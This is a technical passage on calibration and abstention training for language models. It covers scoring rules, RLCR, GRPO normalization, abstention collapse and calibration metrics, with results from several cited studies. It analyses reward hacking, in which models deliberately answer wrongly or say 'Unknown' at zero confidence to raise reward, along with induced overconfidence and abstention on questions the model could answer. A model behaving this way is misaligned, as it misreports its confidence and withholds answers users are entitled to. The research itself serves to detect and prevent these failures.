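A small change to the honest report makes no difference, so the effect of changing the report drops out. The bracket is the extra loss on a right answer compared with a wrong one at the same confidence, and it must never exceed λ. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so any finite reward for correctness is too small for some questions.

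Damani and colleagues state the result for bounded rules, but the loss only needs to be bounded at the low-confidence end of the scale. The log score fails because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. The loss in BAS is also unbounded, but for wrong answers near 100% confidence. That makes the bracket strongly negative, which strengthens the incentive to be right.

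### How much the Brier term can weigh

A designer who cares a great deal about calibration might double the Brier term. The expected reward at honest confidence is then

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative below p = 0.5. The table compares this with the other rewards.

| Probability of being right | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness − log loss | Brier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
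| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Deliberate error at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the doubled term, an honest attempt at a hard question scores −0.12, so a deliberate error scores higher. With the log loss, a deliberate error also scores higher on any question the model is less than about 65% likely to get right.

Tan and colleagues give a general test. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, both smooth functions. The scheme gives the model no reason to misreport its confidence or to answer worse than it can exactly when:

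1. f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) equals g′(c) ÷ c at every confidence between 0 and 1. Call the common value h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition implies that the expected reward for reporting c when the true probability is p has slope (c − p)h(c). The second condition means this reward can't fall as c rises towards p or rise afterwards, so the honest report is at least as good as any other. The expected reward for an honest report changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f never falls and g never rises, this gap is smallest near zero confidence, where the third condition stops it from being negative. If h is negative everywhere, the honest report is the only best one, and a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward. Plain correctness passes the weaker version of the test because it gives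 no reason to answer wrongly, though it doesn't reward honesty either.

Under RLCR, right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence, so it only just meets the third condition, and any heavier Brier term would violate it. Halving the term would raise the expected reward for an honest attempt at a hard question from 0.04 to 0.12, but it would also halve the penalty for misstating the confidence.

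If the Brier term has a weight k greater than 1, the model earns the most reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k. An error penalty of k − 1 produces the same threshold. Doubling the Brier term therefore makes the model give up below 50%, as a designer might want, but it gives the same reward to a false answer at 0% confidence as to "I don't know". An explicit error penalty gives the false answer a lower reward.

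### Deliberate errors in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, with slashes separating the easy, medium and hard groups (all the HotpotQA questions are in the dataset's hard group). The scaled version multiplies the log loss by 1/ln 202 (about 0.19), which satisfies the third condition for confidences above roughly 0.5%.

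| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4 / 75.5 / 32.3 | 53.1 / 39.4 / 41.9 | 62.7 / 42.5 / 21.0 | 65.7 |
| Correctness − Brier | 95.3 / 74.8 / 31.2 | 51.1 / 38.0 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 41.8 / 20.3 | 65.0 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 95.3 / 75.2 / 31.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 53.0 / 23.2 / 9.6 | 65.1 |
| Correctness − log loss | 93.9 / 69.8 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.2 / 6.2 / 2.0 | 64.7 |
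| Correctness − scaled log loss | 95.0 / 74.3 / 31.4 | 53.3 / 40.6 / 42.6 | 62.7 / 42.0 / 20.9 | 65.4 |

On the modified HotpotQA, where some questions lack the documents needed to answer them, doubling the Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by 16% in the easy group, 45% in the medium group and 54% in the hard group. The theory predicts this selective loss. Some of the final responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Calibration improved, so a designer who looked only at calibration would miss the lost answers.

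The theory does not predict everything in the table. With the doubled term, the model should have abandoned most of BigMath's hard questions, which it gets right about a third of the time, but it kept answering them. On DeepMath it abandoned even the easy ones. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking occurs. A model that can't yet tell hard questions from easy ones may in effect make a single decision for the whole dataset. With the correctness reward, average accuracy across the groups was about 68% on BigMath and 66% on HotpotQA, above the break-even point for both hackable rewards. It was about 45% on DeepMath and 42% on the modified HotpotQA, below both break-even points. The losses match this split, although four datasets are too few to confirm the explanation.

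When the reward also included correctness, Damani and colleagues had seen deliberate mistakes only in an artificial task. Their model was shown up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to write −1 with zero confidence if it was very unsure. When trained on correctness minus the log loss, the model almost always wrote −1, and its accuracy was zero. When the Brier score replaced the log loss, it got 34.4% right and had an ECE of 0.02. They found no sign of hacking when they trained on HotpotQA with the log loss, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score. However, the test questions came with all of their relevant documents, while two thirds of the training questions did not, so the test could have missed a model that gave up only when documents were missing.

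### What RLCR achieved

In the main RLCR experiments, the model reasons, gives its answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and then states a confidence. Damani and colleagues used the same models and training questions as their RLVR runs. A third of the HotpotQA questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one, and a third with neither. Each arrow in the table points from the result for the model trained on correctness alone to the result for the one trained with RLCR.

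| Model and training data | Tested on | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Same | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Three maths sets | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Same | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.52 → 0.60 | 0.49 → 0.28 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
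| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7% → 61.3% | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.38 → 0.09 |
| Same | Six other sets | 50.8% → 49.3% | 0.53 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 62.7% → 61.8% | 0.53 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.28 | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Same | Six other sets | 65.5% → 65.6% | 0.62 → 0.71 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.29 → 0.17 |

Calibration improved in every row, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.6 points. In three of the four training runs, the remaining calibration error was larger on unfamiliar material. The first model's confidence was still off by about 21 points on average across the six other datasets, compared with 3 on HotpotQA.

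The Brier scores are less impressive than the ECE results. A model that is right 62% of the time on HotpotQA could get a Brier score of about 0.24 by stating 62% confidence in every answer. Qwen2.5-7B did modestly better than that, OLMo-2 matched it, and Qwen3-8B did worse.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, still far below the 0.34 of a correctness-trained model prompted to analyse its uncertainty. They also trained a separate 7B classifier to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but its AUROC on the six other datasets was only 0.58. On mathematics, the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR matched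 the classifier when they gave the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before training.

That warm-up also reduced accuracy on the five non-mathematical sets to 43.8%. This happened because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field, not because of confidence reward hacking. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. A fall in accuracy under a calibration reward is therefore a reason to read the responses before changing the reward.

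Accuracy and calibration can also conflict during training, even though the best response under RLCR has both. Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right, the update that most improves calibration partly opposes the one that most improves accuracy. The calibration update makes confident responses rarer, which also removes some correct ones. Their calibration objective uses the average confidence over all responses to a question, while RLCR scores each response on its own, so the conflict may be weaker under RLCR.

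### Holding the answer fixed

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by never rewarding the answer. The model answers first, then rates its confidence in that answer from 0 to 10 in a separate step. Training adjusts only the rating, using a log score with the extremes capped. This can't encourage deliberate mistakes, because the answer is already a fixed part of the prompt when the model is scored. The unbounded log score, which was unsafe alongside a correctness reward, does no harm here.

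Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA reduced its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also improved, though the two Qwen models still had ECEs of 0.13 to 0.15. On medical exam questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct hadn't been trained on, its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE stayed at about 0.29, although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

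Because this method holds the answer fixed, it can't teach the model to answer better. A designer who wants both accuracy and calibration has to train for accuracy first. Damani and colleagues tested this sequence by taking their correctness-trained model and applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0%, but AUROC was 0.53 against 0.69 for RLCR, and ECE was 0.08 against 0.03. They suggest that the first stage may have left too little variety in the model's responses for the second to learn from. They tested only their own adaptation of the method, on one model. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report a much higher AUROC, but on a different task. If a model already answers well enough, holding the answer fixed is simpler and removes the incentive to answer wrongly, however heavily calibration is weighted.

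### Several answers at once

A doctor who suspects appendicitis but can't rule out a kidney stone would want to see both, each with a probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to this case. The model lists K different answers with a confidence for each, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss. With honest confidences, an answer with probability p adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the expected reward. For K = 3 this is (2p + p²)/3, which rises with p, so the model still has an incentive to give good answers. At low probabilities, this incentive is stronger than in ordinary RLCR. A 20% answer adds 0.15, compared with 0.04 in ordinary RLCR.

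They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR.

| Test | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of the first answer | ECE of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| Modified HotpotQA | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

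The three-answer model found more correct answers on every test and used far fewer tokens, but on DDXPlus its first choice was right less often. This could be a good tradeoff for a doctor working through a list of possible diagnoses, but not for someone who reads only the first answer.

Calibration was poor on HotpotQA because, as Puri and colleagues found, the model tended to make its three confidences sum to 1. They should sum to 1 if one of the answers has to be right, but the correct answer was among the three on fewer than 30% of questions. Training didn't remove this habit, even though the reward penalizes it.

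### When the stated confidence does not move

A reward that doesn't favor deliberate mistakes can improve a model's stated confidence only if the model sometimes tries a more accurate value during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before any calibration training, three models of up to about 8 billion parameters stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. They then trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics with the RLCR reward. ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model kept using a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

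They explain that training pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Suppose the true probability is 60%, and the model writes 95% in 99 of 100 samples and 60% in the other. The push towards 60% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote the two values equally often. This concentration on a few values need not be permanent, since the model in the *Rewarding Doubt* experiment also began with ratings of mostly 8 or above and ended up using a much wider range.

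Wang and colleagues propose a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and its own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20% are right, the correct responses get a target of 60% and the wrong ones 10%, so the average target is still 20%. They then select responses so that every target value appears equally often, and train the model to copy the reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration and the sorting of right answers from wrong ones, at similar accuracy.

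A larger attempt using the reward alone had even less success. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA with a reward for correctness plus a Brier term. Over 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The runs were only lightly tuned, so they don't show that RLCR fails at this size. But supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the ECE to 0.03. This is another reason to teach a model to use the whole range of confidence before rewarding it for choosing the right level.

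## Make the training algorithm respect the chosen penalty

A scoring rule determines which behavior earns the most reward, but a training algorithm may not reach that behavior. Wu, Liu and colleagues had this problem before they tried using stated confidence. For each mathematics problem, they drew a confidence threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and included it in the prompt with the matching error penalty, t/(1 − t). They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO, using that penalty.

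The trained model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold in the prompt. On AIME 2024, it abstained too much at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and its accuracy there was often below that of a model trained on correctness alone. At t = 1, it still gave wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attributed this to noise from training on so many thresholds at once. Others have argued that one model lacks the capacity to learn every attitude to risk.

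### How normalization hides the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause, the division by the group's standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula. Suppose the model samples eight responses to a question, and six are "I don't know" and two are wrong. The table gives the advantages with and without the division.

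| Error penalty | Wrong, divided | "I don't know", divided | Wrong, undivided | "I don't know", undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| 3 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −2.25 | +0.75 |
| 9 | −1.73 | +0.58 | −6.75 | +2.25 |

With the division, a penalty of 9 has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 1. This happens in every group with only two distinct rewards, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between them. If a fraction f of the responses get the higher reward, then

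advantage of the higher reward = √((1 − f) ÷ f)

advantage of the lower reward = −√(f ÷ (1 − f))

and neither expression contains the penalty.

The size of the penalty still matters in a group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. In the earlier group of two right answers, seven wrong ones and one "I don't know", increasing the penalty from 1 to 9 raises the advantage of "I don't know" from 0.62 to 1.37. But when He and colleagues repeated the random-threshold training, such groups were rare and became rarer. Groups in which every response got the same reward, from which the model learns nothing, eventually dominated.

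Sampling 16 responses per question instead of 8 did not help. On HotpotQA, the mixed groups still disappeared quickly. On mathematics, more of them remained, but the model's abstention rates at different thresholds still largely overlapped, so a shortage of mixed groups may not fully explain the overlap.

### How the threshold moves to one half

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the model rarely answers, the division replaces the chosen penalty with a penalty of 1, which puts the learned threshold at 0.5.

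In a group of eight responses with one answer and seven abstentions, the formulas above give the answer an advantage of +√7 (about 2.65) if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. If the answer is right with probability q, its average advantage is 2.65 × (2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5.

On the medium questions in the running example, the model is right 60% of the time. Under a penalty of 3, answering one earns −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. But when a group contains only one answer, that answer's average advantage is +0.53, so training makes answering more likely. Once answers become common, groups contain several of them, and training makes answering less likely. For groups of eight, the two effects balance when the model answers such questions a little over a quarter of the time. Che and colleagues point out that how often the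 model answers then depends on the group size, which is unrelated to how harmful errors are.

If the chosen penalty is already 1, this substitution changes nothing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used that penalty to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With retrieved documents in the prompt, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version trained with a reward that counted abstaining as an error got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never abstained. Compared with that version, the model trained with the penalty gave about 20 fewer wrong answers and about 4 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

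Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping the reward at 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so these runs amount to training with three different error penalties.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right among answers given |
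|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 68% |
| 0 | 1 | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 76% |

Abstention rose with the penalty, so the division did not completely remove the penalty's effect. Mixed groups may have been more common here, and each model was trained with only one penalty. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they scored all three models with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, the model in the last row scores 3.1 points per 100 questions and the one in the middle row scores −1.6.

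*TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed penalty of 1 treats all questions as equally difficult. It sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p, where p is the share of correct answers among the model's attempts at that question. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is still better exactly when p is below 0.5. The change only doubles the difference in average reward between abstaining and answering.

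### Three changes that make the threshold matter

He and colleagues first removed the division by the standard deviation. The size of the penalty then affects training, but some penalties are very large. A wrong answer loses 9 points at a threshold of 90% and only 0.11 at 10%, so questions with high thresholds can dominate training and make it unstable.

They therefore multiplied all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where b controls how strongly the rewards shrink at high thresholds. The average reward for answering becomes

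(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹ × (q − t)

which is positive exactly when q is above t, so the best decision is the same for every b.

| Threshold | Right / wrong at b = 0 | Right / wrong at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 50% | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 / −9 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

Finally, they raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training so that the model would first learn to tell thresholds apart under large penalties and then settle under smaller ones. They call the whole method RLEC.

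They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from a version of HotpotQA with some documents removed. The prompt set a threshold of 0 for a tenth of the questions and one drawn uniformly from 0 to 90% for the rest. Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated threshold from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the original random-threshold method, with a fixed penalty of 1, or on correctness alone hardly changed their behavior as the threshold rose.

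When He and colleagues put the division back, the abstention curves for different thresholds nearly overlapped again. This is their best evidence that the division was a cause of the earlier failure. But the curves also overlapped without the division when b was fixed at 1. With b fixed at 0, the curves separated early, but the abstention rate fluctuated sharply. All these versions have the same best policy, but the model learned it in only some of them.

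The evidence for the schedule itself is weaker. Keeping b at 0.5 gave slightly better calibration on the final tests, while the schedule gave slightly higher accuracy when the model had to answer every question (46.6% against 45.8%, averaged over benchmarks). He and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The model also responded to changes of one percentage point in the threshold. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, abstention rose fairly smoothly as the threshold went from 0 to 95%, a slightly wider range than the one used in training. The number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones.

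However, the model did not reliably reach the accuracy threshold set in the prompt. At a threshold of 90%, its answers were right 81% of the time on average. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell 38 percentage points short of the threshold on average, almost the same shortfall as for the model trained only on correctness. A larger model with 30 billion parameters did little better on these questions. Training a model to follow a threshold on mathematics and document questions evidently does not teach it which obscure facts it knows.

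### How a penalized model can stop answering

Even without the division, a model can learn to abstain on questions it would get right. Che and colleagues trace this to the way a model learns from its own samples.

Let P be the probability that the model answers a question, and write it as P = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), where v is a number that training adjusts. If answering earns m points on average and abstaining earns 0, the expected score is P × m. A small change in v changes this score at the rate

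P(1 − P) × m

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when P is 0.0001. A model that almost never answers is rarely rewarded for answering during training, even if answering would score higher.

Developers often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model, and expect it to prevent such extremes. If v₀ is the starting value of v, the pull back towards it is proportional to

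P(1 − P) × (v − v₀)

This contains the same factor, so the reward's effect and the pull towards the starting model weaken together. The KL penalty averages over the current model's responses, so when the model nearly always abstains, the answers it now rarely writes get almost no weight.

The KL penalty also does little to discourage a model from abstaining on every question. If the starting model answers 88% of questions, always abstaining incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, times the KL coefficient. At a typical coefficient of 0.01, this is 0.02 points per question. In the running example with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, a model that answers a random 88% of the questions loses about 0.65 points per question, so always abstaining scores far better. Answering only the easy questions scores best, but training may not find that policy.

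According to Che and colleagues, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below the confidence threshold.
- The model decides whether to answer different questions through a shared output with a limited range, so that learning to abstain on hard questions also makes it abstain on easy ones.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model can choose during training.

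If each question had its own adjustable v, training would approach the correct threshold as the KL coefficient shrank. The running example meets the first condition at a penalty of 3, where answering every question scores −220, but not at a penalty of 1, where doing so scores 40.

During the collapse, the average reward rises towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1 divided by training time, so the reward curve looks like progress. The model can eventually recover because it slowly learns to favor the questions with positive expected reward, but this may take longer than any realistic training run.

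Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on short factual questions, chosen so that answering every question would lose points. The first token had to be either answer or refuse, so they could read P exactly. They used the RLOO algorithm, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation.

On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median P fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run without the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, the median P stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed run, the gradients from the reward and from the KL penalty on answering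 were both practically zero.

A single run with the 7B model showed both the collapse and the recovery. This model abstained more often at the start, and when abstention was available it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median P still fell to about 0.0001 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900, though the mean reached only 0.65.

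These experiments make the mechanism credible, but they limit the model's first token to two options. In ordinary training, a model can reason first and then abstain in its own words, which Che and colleagues did not test. The results of Wei and colleagues also suggest that meeting the first condition does not always lead to collapse. On CRAG without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B initially got 31% of questions right and 48% wrong, so answering lost points on average at their penalty of 1. After training it was much more selective, but it still answered about a third of the questions, getting 25% right and 9% wrong.

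### Train the decision or the confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and give a confidence, and the deployer applies the threshold afterwards. They use the RLCR reward but give correctness more weight than the Brier score (twice as much in their experiments), so that improving even the answers least likely to be correct raises the reward.

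A confidence report avoids the vanishing factor because the model gives one for every question. Under the Brier score, the expected reward changes with the reported confidence c at the rate 2(q − c), which is largest in size when c is furthest from the true probability q. Che and colleagues also tried making the score constant below the deployment threshold. The learned confidence then moved to the threshold and the deployed results were never better, which is another reason to keep some weight on every threshold.

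With the 1.5B model, this training raised the share of questions answered at deployment from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. If that score covers the same questions as the accuracy figure, assigning 69% confidence to every answer would have scored about 0.21, so users may have learned little about individual answers from the model's confidence. The 7B model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. For both models, a small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state. The experiments do not show that the same training works for confidence percentages the model writes out.

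RLEC trains abstention directly, and its success is consistent with the collapse result. He and colleagues used no KL penalty, let the model reason before deciding, and rewarded it for answering everything on a tenth of the training questions. Their rewards also make the first condition for collapse harder to meet. Averaged over the thresholds they used, answering everything loses points at the start of training only if accuracy is below about 58%, and at the end only if it is below about 41%. RLEC shows that one model can learn to follow different thresholds under these conditions, but Che and colleagues show that a penalty can fail under other conditions even when its best policy is the right one. Training RLEC on their harder mixture of questions, with a KL penalty, would directly test how far its success extends.

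He and colleagues did compare RLEC with RLCR, using the score a user would get averaged over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%.

| Model | Score, RLCR | Score, RLEC | Average shortfall, RLCR | Average shortfall, RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | **0.173** | 0.153 | 0.156 | **0.114** |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.146 | **0.188** | 0.092 | **0.083** |

The shortfall is how far accuracy on the answered questions falls below the threshold, or zero if accuracy meets it. It can be misleading because He and colleagues set accuracy to zero when a model answers nothing. The smaller RLCR model has a shortfall of exactly 0.090 on four of the eight benchmarks. A model that meets every threshold up to 80% and abstains completely at 90% would have the same shortfall, even though abstaining is not overconfidence. Neither method is clearly better on this evidence.

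A confidence report is the safer starting point if the penalty is high relative to the model's accuracy, or if different users will apply their own thresholds to the same answer. Direct training has an advantage if nothing downstream can apply a threshold, or if fine control matters. The RLCR model in this comparison gave its confidence to only one decimal place, such as 0.7 or 0.8, so a threshold of 0.75 had the same effect as one of 0.8.

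### Overconfidence from a proper score

The problem with GRPO's division can remain even when a model is trained to report its confidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict partly random events, with the log score as the reward. The log score is strictly proper, but GRPO still produced extreme overconfidence.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the responses in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. If the event happens, 90% has the better log score by 0.25. If it does not, 70% has the better score by 1.10. On average, 70% is better by

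0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.15

After the division, the better prediction in each group gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, regardless of the size of the gap. The 90% prediction scores better 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favors it over the honest 70%. Losing the size of the gap also hid the error penalty, and here it removes the extra penalty for a confident mistake.

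The distortion is smaller at first when the group's predictions are more spread out. Bereket and Leskovec show that it grows as the model's predictions gather on one side of 50%, because rewards then vary more when the less likely outcome occurs. The division gives those cases less weight, and the resulting overconfidence increases the imbalance.

In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO drove every prediction to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. Qwen3-4B was then trained to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell.

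| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy was nearly the same in all four cases, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the damage. Removing the division also seems to reduce accuracy very little in ordinary training. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on correctness alone, its average accuracy was 47.3% with the division and 47.1% without it.

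The same distortion could affect a model that rates its own answers, even in subjects where nothing is random. If all the model's samples for a question give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong. Among questions the model cannot tell apart, whether that answer is right is then as unpredictable to it as a chance event. The effect should be weaker when the samples give different answers, because right and wrong responses then appear in the same group.

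### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

The conflict between accuracy and calibration that Ma and colleagues identified has a different cause. When both rewards act on the whole response, lowering an overconfident model's confidence can also make correct responses rarer. The size of the conflict depends on the covariance between confidence and correctness, so it disappears if the two are unrelated.

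The DCPO method separates the correctness update from the confidence update. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward applies only to tokens before the marker, and the confidence reward applies only to those after it. Both updates still change the same model weights, so the separation is incomplete. Unlike methods that train confidence after accuracy, DCPO trains both at once.

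For each response, the target confidence is halfway between the group's accuracy and that response's score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If two of eight responses are right, the right ones get a target of 62.5% and the wrong ones 12.5%. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than using the response's score alone.

Ma and colleagues reward the model for a small absolute distance to this target, which brings back the problem with absolute error. If the model cannot distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones in that group, it maximizes its reward by always reporting 12.5%, although the true figure is 25%. With squared distance, the best report would be 25%. Their proof that the method leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

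Even so, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues applied both rewards to the whole response and kept the rest of the method the same, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

It is harder to judge how much RLCR reduces accuracy. The GRPO model was right 60.4% of the time with its usual prompt, but only 57.4% when also prompted for a confidence. RLCR was less than one point below the second figure. But on two sets of programming problems, RLCR was 3 to 5 points less accurate than GRPO, while DCPO roughly matched GRPO. If a combined reward lowers accuracy, separate updates are worth trying, ideally with squared distance instead of absolute distance.

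### What to watch in the training logs

Average reward alone can hide most of these failures. A developer can catch them early by recording a few other quantities.

1. Plot right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If the average reward is climbing towards zero while both kinds of answer disappear, the model is probably collapsing into silence.

2. Before training, set aside a few hundred questions that the model gets right when it has to answer. Check how often it chooses to answer them, starting within the first ten steps, since the collapse in the 1.5B model was that fast.

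3. If the prompt states a threshold, measure abstention on the same held-out questions at 10%, 50% and 90%. The three curves should separate. They may take a while, because in one of He and colleagues' runs this happened only after about 400 steps.

4. Count how many groups contain one, two or three distinct rewards. If nearly all contain one or two and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, changing the penalty will have little effect.

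5. Record the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty separately. If both are close to zero and the model rarely answers, a larger KL coefficient is unlikely to help. Sharp spikes suggest that a few large penalties are dominating the updates.

6. For stated confidence, track a proper score on held-out questions and plot how often the model uses each value. In Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment, the held-out log score under GRPO began to fall early in training. A pile-up at 1% and 99% is a reason to remove the division before changing the scoring rule.

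## Test whether the trained model's uncertainty is honest

A model trained under a proper scoring rule may still misreport its confidence. The training algorithm may have distorted the reward, or the model may never have produced low percentages during training. Only a test on new questions can reveal this. The tester has to choose the measure carefully, because some popular measures give better scores to a model that ignores the differences between questions.

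### What the Brier score, ECE and AUROC measure

In the running example of easy, medium and hard questions, ECE is zero for both the honest percentages and a constant 56.7%, while the Brier score is lower for the honest ones. Murphy's split from earlier divides the Brier score into calibration error and the variance of outcomes within each group. Dividing the second part again isolates what the model gains by telling questions apart:

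Brier score = calibration error + outcome variance − discrimination

Outcome variance is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), so it does not depend on the reports. Discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy.

| Stated on easy, medium and hard questions | Calibration error | Outcome variance | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
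| 90%, 60%, 20% | 0 | 0.2456 | 0.0822 | 0.1633 |
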